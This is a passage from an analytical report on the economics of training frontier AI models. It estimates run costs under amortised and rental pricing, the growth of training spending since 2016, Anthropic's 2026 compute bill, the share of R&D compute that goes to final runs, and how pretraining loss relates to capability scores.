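Headlines that GPT-4 "cost $40 million" and "cost $800 million" could therefore both be correct, the first giving the amortised cost and the second the purchase price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues consider amortised cost more useful for understanding the economics of training and running models over time, and the purchase price more useful for judging who can enter the business and how much capital they put at risk. Even the purchase price excludes the building. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up only 60% of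 the total cost of owning it.

For a company deciding whether to start a run, rent is often the best guide to the cost, even if it owns every chip. A training run gives up the income the company could earn by leasing the chips to others or using them to serve customers. When chips are scarce, amortised cost can be far below that lost income. The H100 came out four years ago, so the amortisation formula now values the $40,000 of hardware at about $11,000 and puts its cost at 40 cents an hour. Electricity brings that to 50 to 66 cents, but renters were paying $2.74 in October. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on old H100s costs about $40 million at amortised cost and $190 million at the rental price. The formula assumes that old chips lose value steadily, but their rent rose by about 40% in the six months to April 2026.

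The methods do agree for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours. It got a median cost of $490 million both from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and from depreciation and electricity. This agreement is little evidence that the number of chip-hours is right, because both calculations use the same number. Epoch inferred it from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. Epoch also puts the run's compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over 246 million chip-hours, that is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which seems high for a model with a large RL stage. At 40% utilisation, the same compute would have cost about $690 million at $2 an hour.

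### Growth since 2016

The best-known study of the trend, also by Cottier and Rahman's group, is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). It estimated costs for up to 45 models, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The amortised cost of the final run, including electricity, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or 2.6 at cloud prices. The revised paper covers 41 models and gives factors of 2.4 for amortised cost and 2.5 at cloud prices. GPT-4 was the most expensive publicly announced run, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

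Part of the uncertainty comes from Google's TPUs, chips that it designs and uses for training but has never sold. Cottier and colleagues therefore had to estimate what a TPU was worth, partly from the cost of manufacturing comparable hardware. Excluding models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year. The choice between amortised cost and rent greatly changes the estimate for a single model but hardly affects the growth rate.

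For four models, Cottier and colleagues also included the cost of experiments and the pay of research staff. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of development cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy only 2% to 6%. These figures count equity as part of staff pay. Without it, the staff share falls to between about a fifth and a third. The staff share was highest for Gemini Ultra, whose paper lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues think the Gemini figure is unusually high, both because TPUs are cheap for Google and because they had to guess how much of their time most contributors gave to the project. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, hardware cost over the whole of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, and spending on staff roughly kept pace, so the staff share changed little. The shares may be quite different now, since the estimates cover only four models, none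 later than 2023.

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, assuming costs grew from GPT-4's $40 million by a factor of 2.4 a year. They noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a single run to cost close to that much as early as 2024.

Epoch's database does not yet contain a billion-dollar run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart that tracks the most expensive run in that database, shows a roughly tenfold rise from GPT-4 to July 2026, into the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. The cost therefore grew by a factor of about 2.0 a year. If it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, the record would have been near $740 million by then. The shortfall is modest and depends on the end date. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 alone, the cost grew by a factor of 2.9 a year. The database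 also covers only some models, and a company could have spent a billion dollars on a run without publishing enough for anyone to estimate it. The forecast also referred to amortised cost. Costs at cloud prices were about twice as high, so on the same trend they reach a billion dollars about nine months earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, but the title of the same work, Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024), implies 2.8. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5. These figures may rest on different models and years, so they don't establish that growth has sped up. The highest rate is consistent with costs having risen faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2016.

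### Why compute has grown faster than cost

On a given day, cost is proportional to compute, because every operation takes the same fraction of a chip-hour and every chip-hour has the same price. This is only approximately true for very large runs. A bigger cluster has more connections and more parts that can fail, which tends to lower utilisation, and an order for 100,000 chips can raise the price in a tight market. But these effects are small compared with the tenfold differences in compute that a scaling law deals with.

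The amount of compute a dollar buys changes from year to year. Epoch's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* reports that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 per year from 2010 to May 2024. If cost grew by a factor of 2.4 per year, each dollar bought about 1.7 (4/2.4) to 2.1 (5/2.4) times as much compute as the year before.

Better chips account for most of this. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that release prices have doubled only about every five years. The chips' 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, so performance per dollar has doubled every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.41 a year. Epoch's *Trends in AI* gives a slightly higher factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, based on what companies actually spent on chips. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024,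 then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. A company that used the average trend to draw up its budget in early 2024 would therefore have overestimated the improvement up to that point.

A factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 a year remains unexplained. Changes in number format could explain part of it. A chip can multiply short, less precise numbers faster than long ones, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and in some cases 8-bit ones. Denain and Wu, for example, assume a peak speed about 1.5 times higher for a model trained with 8-bit numbers. Cottier and colleagues based depreciation on the yearly trend in 32-bit speed, which does not include these one-time gains. Google's cheap TPUs also lower the measured cost. Without the TPU models, costs grew threefold a year. At that rate, a dollar bought only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much compute each year,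 and better chips could explain most or all of that increase.

Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year, which lets a developer get more compute out of the same cluster. That slows the growth of spending on hardware purchases but doesn't lower the cost per operation, because using a cluster for twice as long doubles the wear or rent.

The remaining factor may also be partly an illusion, because the two growth rates come from different sets of models. A direct comparison of two models gives a lower figure. Epoch's data put GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and about $200,000 in 2023 dollars, or 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. The figure for Grok 4 is about 10¹⁸. That is a 31-fold improvement in just under nine years, or a factor of about 1.5 a year, close to the improvement in chips alone. Two models cannot establish a trend, though, and compute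 per dollar varied more than fourfold among the systems Epoch lists from the months around GNMT's release.

The newer growth rates imply a similar figure. *Trends in AI* reports that compute grows fivefold a year and cost grows by a factor of 3.5, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. At these rates, the industry takes about 17 months to increase compute tenfold, and the cost of the largest run rises sixfold over that time.

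A developer gets this benefit only if it moves to newer chips or rents fall. In 2026 rents mostly rose. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) contrasts this rise with a steep fall in the prices AI companies charge users. A company that signed a one-year contract for H100s in April 2026, at the middle of the price range, got about 30% less compute for its money than one that signed the previous October.

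## What do frontier runs cost in 2026, and what share of the bill are they?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 probably cost no more than a few hundred million dollars each to train, at rental prices. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone. It spent most of the difference on experiments, unreleased models, generating training data, and inference for customers.

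### The price of 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he put most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, below 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far below. LessWrong forum user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that these compute figures include post-training and reinforcement learning (RL).

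McCandlish was commenting on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by his colleague Kaplan (2026) that made Anthropic's pretraining losses public. Both men are also listed first on the 2020 study that introduced scaling laws for language models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have improved recent models so much that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and RL need so much of it.

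The cost formula gives these prices for a run at the 10²⁶ limit:

| Assumption | Cost of the run | Share of $9.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chips at $3.68 an hour, 40% utilisation | $114 million | 1.2% |
| H100 chips at $2.00 an hour, 40% utilisation | $139 million | 1.4% |
| H100 chips at $2.74 an hour, 40% utilisation | $190 million | 1.9% |
| H100 chips at $2.00 an hour, half of the operations in RL at 10% utilisation | $347 million | 3.5% |

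The last row may be the most realistic for a model with a long RL stage, although Anthropic has not said how it divides a run between pretraining and RL. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a run with the same number of operations would cost about half as much in 8-bit. Anthropic also trains on Google's and Amazon's chips, which may be cheaper per operation.

McCandlish spoke of "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with a higher figure for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5, which would cost about $420 million at $2 an hour. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview model, quotes an earlier and higher guess by the AI safety researcher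 Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP, or $1.4 billion at the same rate. He based this on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, which is a weak basis for estimating a single run because a company can use most of its compute for other things.

McCandlish's statement is better evidence than either guess because he works at the company, but it gives no figures for individual models. It also supports Anthropic's position on regulation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the frontier models covered by their safety rules, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026.

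### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is much better documented than its training runs because the company is preparing to sell shares and has filed an S-1, the registration statement that US law requires. This expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). An amended filing added the third quarter, when the expense was $9.9 billion, more than in the previous six months combined (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026).

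At $2 an hour, $9.9 billion would rent more than two million H100s for the quarter. They could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough for 71 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which, according to the filing quoted by Dina, "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year terms. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes that quarter's operating loss mainly to this short-term compute and a non-cash charge for donations.

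In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares Anthropic's current rate of close to $40 billion a year with $433 million in 2023. He finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, by 3x a year.

Even if Anthropic trained many models, the runs would account for only a small part of its compute bill. Suppose it trained ten in the first nine months of 2026, each with the full 10²⁶ FLOP. At $139 million each, they would cost $1.4 billion, or 7% of the $18.8 billion it spent on compute in that time. If two of the ten took 10²⁷ FLOP, as Greenblatt guessed for Mythos, the total would be $3.9 billion, or 21%. Both totals could be too high, because Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining an existing model and release later versions of it. In that case, the ten models would share much of their compute.

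### Where the rest goes

Anthropic estimates that research and development (R&D) made up most of its compute bill for the first half of 2026, and serving customers less than a third, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is more than $4.5 billion for R&D and less than $3 billion for serving customers.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it allocates compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of this and two other measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow, which are how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from within, which would help because outsiders can't otherwise check how a company classifies its computing.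 It expects the figures to shift if AI companies agree to slow down.

R&D compute includes much more than final runs. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas before a company commits to a run, and the training of unreleased models. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers often have to test it at several sizes, and most ideas never reach a final run. Experiments also use chips less efficiently, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for errors or prepare the next test.

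McCandlish's total includes the RL used to train a released model, but presumably leaves out trial runs with other tasks or scoring rules. Those trials could be expensive for a company that, according to 机器之心, operates thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks.

An unreleased model may still be useful. Kaplan's article plots three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the one with the lowest loss is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally. The cost of training it would be part of the compute bill, but McCandlish's statement covers only released models.

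### Final runs at three companies

The best evidence on the share of R&D compute that goes into final runs is a comparison of OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' R&D compute spending from the documents for their January 2026 share sales. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each published model, using the formula above. Because a company pays for a model's development months before release, they matched each spending period to models released one quarter later. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

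The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Company and spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

A final run here includes pretraining and post-training. If a company released a base model and a version with further training, the base was counted only once. For the Chinese companies, the calculation was repeated 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rent and any undisclosed FLOP.

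MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's final runs, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The original 22.6% may be too high, because Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives almost the same amount for MiniMax, $142 million, for only the last three of the four quarters. If that breakdown is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and final runs took a smaller share.

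Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its R&D figure covers only the compute it buys from other companies and omits any research on its own hardware. However, most of its research seems to run on outside services.

All three shares are of spending. The final runs' share of all FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently and so perform fewer operations per dollar.

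Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether those behind the frontier spend proportionally less on experiments. Such companies might, because they can learn from the leaders which methods work and can train their models on a leading model's answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. The study's only figure for a frontier company is OpenAI's, which is two years old.

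### Compute, customers and staff

Compute is the largest expense at all three companies whose total spending Epoch AI could break down. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch's dollar figures, which include non-cash expenses such as stock-based pay.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
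| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from official documents. Anthropic's are less certain, because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections near the end of 2025. The reports put model training at $4.1 billion. For inference, Epoch AI took the reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue and assumed that the remaining 60%, or $2.7 billion, was compute. Together, training and inference come to $6.8 billion. The S-1 lists $2.334 billion for all compute in the first half of 2025, so spending would have had to nearly double in the second half to reach that total, which is quite possible given how fast Anthropic was growing.

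On these figures, inference accounted for 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. It accounted for less than a third in the first half of 2026, according to the S-1. The share may have fallen, but the definitions of research and service spending may also differ between the two sources.

Staff costs have grown more slowly than compute costs. Dina reports that Anthropic's personnel expense was $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion of pay in shares. A year earlier the total was $489 million. Even if all of Anthropic's staff but only half of its compute were devoted to developing models, staff would now be about 26% of development cost, below the 29% to 49% that Cottier and colleagues found for older models.

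### Price tags of single models

Published costs for individual models range from a few million dollars to several billion. They cover different expenses, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

| Model | Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | $5.6 million | Rent for the final run | The company's chip-hours at an assumed $2 |
| Hailuo 02 (2025) | $18 million | Rent for the final run | Outside estimate, 90% interval $5 million to $51 million |
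| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | "a few tens of millions" | Training, not defined further | Private message from the company |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million | Hardware wear and electricity for the final run | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | Rent, or wear and electricity, for training | Outside estimate from vague company statements |
| Mythos (2026) | $1.4 billion | Rent for 10²⁷ FLOP | Speculation about the FLOP |

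DeepSeek's figure is the smallest and the easiest to check. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplies 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by $2. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C = 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining, that is 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is a believable utilisation, so the low figure seems right for the costs it includes. It excludes staff, chip purchases and, as DeepSeek states, earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as at the three companies above, all of that compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

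Anthropic corrected Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written about Sonnet 3.7, telling him that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the correction on his blog. At $139 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, $20 million to $50 million would correspond to about 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A later Claude model at the 10²⁶ limit would thus have used three to seven times as much compute. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill grew more than eightfold between the first half of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, so its other computing may well have grown faster than its typical final run.

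OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost $480 million in total, which is a rough upper limit on the cost of any one of them, including GPT-4.5, the largest.

Claims of $3 billion to $5 billion for a single model are much harder to reconcile with the published numbers. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that much money would buy 2.2 to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 22 to 36 times the limit that McCandlish gave for most of the year's Claude models. The claimed cost is close to what Anthropic spent on training all its models in 2025 ($4.1 billion) or what OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024 ($5 billion). A company could arrive at such a figure in good faith by attributing a year's R&D spending to one major release, but the figure would then be the cost of a research programme, not of one model. A claim like this is of little use for planning unless it comes with the number of chip-hours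 or a list of what it covers.

A single run could still cost billions of dollars soon. Nesov guesses that a pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would cost $2.1 billion on H100s at $2 an hour, or $1.7 billion on B200s at the index price.

### What one more run costs

A company deciding whether to do another training run should count only the costs it would avoid by cancelling the run, which economists call the marginal cost. This excludes experiments the company has already paid for and the salaries of people it would employ anyway.

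The largest part of the marginal cost is chip time, which counts even on chips the company already leases, because it could use them for something else. Anthropic was buying half of its compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, so each chip-hour it kept free of training could, at least in principle, have saved it from buying one at the expensive short-term rate. That rate therefore seems the right one for the extra run, even if the run uses cheaper leased chips. If short-term compute cost twice as much as the $2 in the example, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $280 million instead of $139 million.

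The marginal cost also includes some research that the company would not pay for if it cancelled the run. A run ten times larger than any before it may need its own test runs, new software to keep more chips working together, and longer evaluation. The company should also allow for failure. If one large run in five used its full budget without producing a usable model, each usable model would cost 25% more on average.

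OpenAI's 10% share is an average over a year's work, so multiplying the price of each run by ten won't reliably give the total bill. A company that enlarges its final run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP adds about $1.25 billion in chip time, but it doesn't have to repeat all its earlier experiments at ten times the size. If its supply of chips is fixed, it would have to run fewer experiments. At $1.4 billion, the larger run would take up to 31% of the R&D compute that Anthropic used in the first half of 2026, and the experiments it displaced might have found a cheaper way to reach the same loss.

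A final run can be worth paying for even when the whole programme loses money. In an invented example, a company has spent $1.25 billion on experiments, needs $139 million for the final run, and expects the finished model to earn $500 million after the cost of serving customers. It should train the model, because the run would earn $361 million more than it costs. But the whole programme would lose $889 million, so the company should not begin research on the next generation if it expects the same result.

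The company should therefore consider the whole programme's cost earlier, before it hires the researchers, signs the leases or starts the experiments. As it makes these commitments, it can avoid fewer of the costs, and by the time it has a tested method and a cluster ready, it can avoid little more than the cost of the chip time.

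## Does a lower loss make a model more capable?

A lower loss usually makes a pretrained model more capable, and researchers can predict the model's average test score from its loss fairly well. Loss predicts the finished model's capability much less well, because reinforcement learning (RL) and other later training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, yet 3.7 scored 10.5 points higher on a general index of capability. Recently, the best score on that index has taken about nine months to rise by that much.

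### From loss to test scores

Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. To forecast a larger model's score, they usually predict its loss with a scaling law, then convert that loss into a score using a second curve fitted to smaller models.

Gadre and colleagues showed in 2024 how well this can work. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text, and found that the average error on a set of tasks followed a simple curve:

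Error = ε − k / P^s

P is the perplexity, ε is roughly the error of a model that guesses, and k and s are fitted constants. Gadre's team predicted the loss of their largest model from experiments that used 300 times less compute than the model. Predicting its average error took more compute, but still 20 times less than the model. At the same ratios, forecasts for a $139 million run would cost about $0.5 million for the loss and $7 million for the average error.

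The average covered 17 tasks on which even a small model did clearly better than guessing, and scores on single tasks were harder to predict than the average. A company planning a larger run probably cares most about tasks that its small models cannot do at all, and the small models' scores on those tasks give it no trend to extend.

Loss also seems to matter more than size itself. Among Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, perplexity predicted results on 74 multiple-choice tasks well, regardless of model size.

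Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, also in 2024, made forecasts without training any models. They collected the published scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying numbers could summarise a model's results across many benchmarks. Within a family of models built in the same way, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mainly in how much capability they got from the same compute. They called these patterns observational scaling laws and used them to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests. The method takes little compute, but a company with a new training recipe has to train a few models before it knows how efficient the recipe is.

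In a two-step forecast, any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. In December 2025, researchers working with models of up to 17 billion parameters reported more accurate extrapolations when they skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of compute.

Scores on individual benchmarks can still be erratic, partly because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 35% but one wrong option 40%, so it answers incorrectly, although its loss on the right answer has fallen. To forecast the score, a researcher would also have to predict how probability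 shifts among the wrong answers.

Forecasts for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are less directly tied to the scaling law. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on past data. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of capability and converted it into a score. To forecast frontier agents, they chose a method that starts from the release date. This method can indicate what the industry will have achieved by next year, but not what a company would gain by making its next run ten times larger.

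### How a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model fails the whole task if it gets any step wrong. If the model has an independent probability f of failing each step, it completes the task with probability (1 − f)^100. In the invented example below, the irreducible loss is 1.8, and each generation of models halves both the reducible loss and the failure rate per step. According to the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute.

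| Generation | Loss | Failure rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.200 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2.000 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.900 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.850 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.825 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 1.813 | 0.31% | 97% | 73% |

The loss falls by 0.2 between the first two generations, but the model still almost never completes the long task. The loss falls by only 0.025 between the fourth and fifth, yet the success rate rises by 25 percentage points. A company that looked only at completed tasks could have given up after the second generation, even though that model was over 200 times as likely to succeed as the first. Measuring the failure rate per step would have shown the progress.

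Customers generally pay for completed tasks, so a very small fall in loss can be worth a lot of money at one scale and almost nothing at another, even though the exponent is the same throughout the table. To tell which case applies to its product, a company needs to know how long its customers' tasks are and how often its model fails at each step.

An error is less likely to make a real task fail, because some errors are harmless and a good agent notices and corrects others. If later training taught the third-generation model to catch and repair half of its errors, its success rate on the long task would rise from 8% to 28%. That is as much as it would gain from 50 times the pretraining compute, but its pretraining loss would not change.

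### Equal losses and unequal models

The article by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shows that something similar has happened with real models by comparing pretraining losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index combines many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, in which each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. A model's accuracy rises roughly in line with its capability unless the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for it. A standard S-shaped curve has this form:

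Accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the known results. It doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, which helps because benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and older models are rarely run on newer benchmarks.

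The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so ten points near the top may not mean the same practical improvement as ten points lower down. Anthropic calculates its own version, which adds internal benchmarks. According to the short guide to the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced this version in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

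These are the scores on Anthropic's version, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can be compared only within a company, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units. Between the two companies, only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). One difference in how they measure loss is that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, and this lowers their loss per token. For example, a word with a total loss of 1.2 has an average loss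 per token of 1.2 if it is one token and 0.6 if it is split into two, though the model predicts the word equally well.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learn through RL to work through a problem in writing before they answer. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the score rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Lower loss therefore probably helped, but later training helped more, since o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better pretrained base.

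The index is precise enough to support this comparison. In the public version, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures, with 90% confidence intervals about three points wide. The 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be partly noise, but the 7.6-point gap between 3.6 and 3.7 is much harder to explain that way. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This makes comparisons between the companies less reliable but hardly affects comparisons within one company.

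The industry as a whole shows a similar pattern. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the public index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI separately dates the acceleration to April 2024 and says it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more RL. That estimated date is five months before the first reasoning models, so either it is imprecise or something else contributed. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

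In 2026, however, loss and capability improved together. This table gives the figures for Claude models from June to November that 机器之心 took from Anthropic's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
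| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line fitted to these seven points rises by 5.6 index points for each 0.01 that the loss falls, and every model is within 2.6 points of it. Anthropic was probably also improving its post-training over those months, so the slope probably includes the effect of both changes. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 offer a better comparison because they entered post-training in the same batch. Their losses differ by 0.006 and their scores by 2.0 points, or 3.3 points per 0.01, but two models with such close scores aren't enough to establish the rate. A planner also can't apply either rate to the improvement of 0.021 that the refit predicts from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, because that loss is in different units.

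### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki argues that the methods developers add after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress a very large amount of text.

Compression and prediction are the same task. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the minimum number of bits needed to store a token equals the model's loss on that token, calculated with a base-2 logarithm. A token given a 50% probability takes one bit, and one given about 0.1% takes ten. Practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the minimum total for a long text. Pretraining therefore directly trains a model to store text in as little space as possible.

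To compress text well, a model has to find the regularities behind it. Word frequencies and grammar save the most space at first. Once a model has learned those, further savings come only from harder patterns. A model that can multiply needs almost no space for the answers in an arithmetic book, and one that can follow a proof can better predict its next line. On this view, a small fall in loss late in the curve may reflect difficult skills that matter on only a small fraction of tokens. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model, quotes the model's team expressing a similar belief, "Lower test loss means greater intelligence," and joking that a model is its loss on the company's own code.

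Pachocki's view is compatible with the scores of o1 and o3, because the same base model can produce weak or strong products depending on how much of its ability later training draws out. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he observed that written reasoning clearly improves a model's answers but does not lower its perplexity, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

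He also writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went further and wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to estimate revenue, because it can't work out what it will have to sell from a forecast that something valuable will appear at a loss of 0.69.

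The mathematical results are also weak evidence about pretraining, because the models that produced them had gone through reinforcement learning too. The relation between loss and capability has not been stable. According to 机器之心, the independent evaluator METR found no acceleration in the capability index comparable to the acceleration in OpenAI's loss since early 2026.

### Kaplan's three objections

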